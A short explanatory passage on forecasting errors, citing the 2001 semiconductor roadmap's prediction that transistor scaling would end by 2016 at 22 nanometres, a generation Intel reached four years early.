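The same people can make both errors. In 2001, the roadmap's editors described 30 years of "relentless scaling" but thought scaling would probably end by 2016, at the 22-nanometre generation. Intel reached that generation four years early, using a transistor the editors had listed, and manufacturers have introduced several denser generations since.
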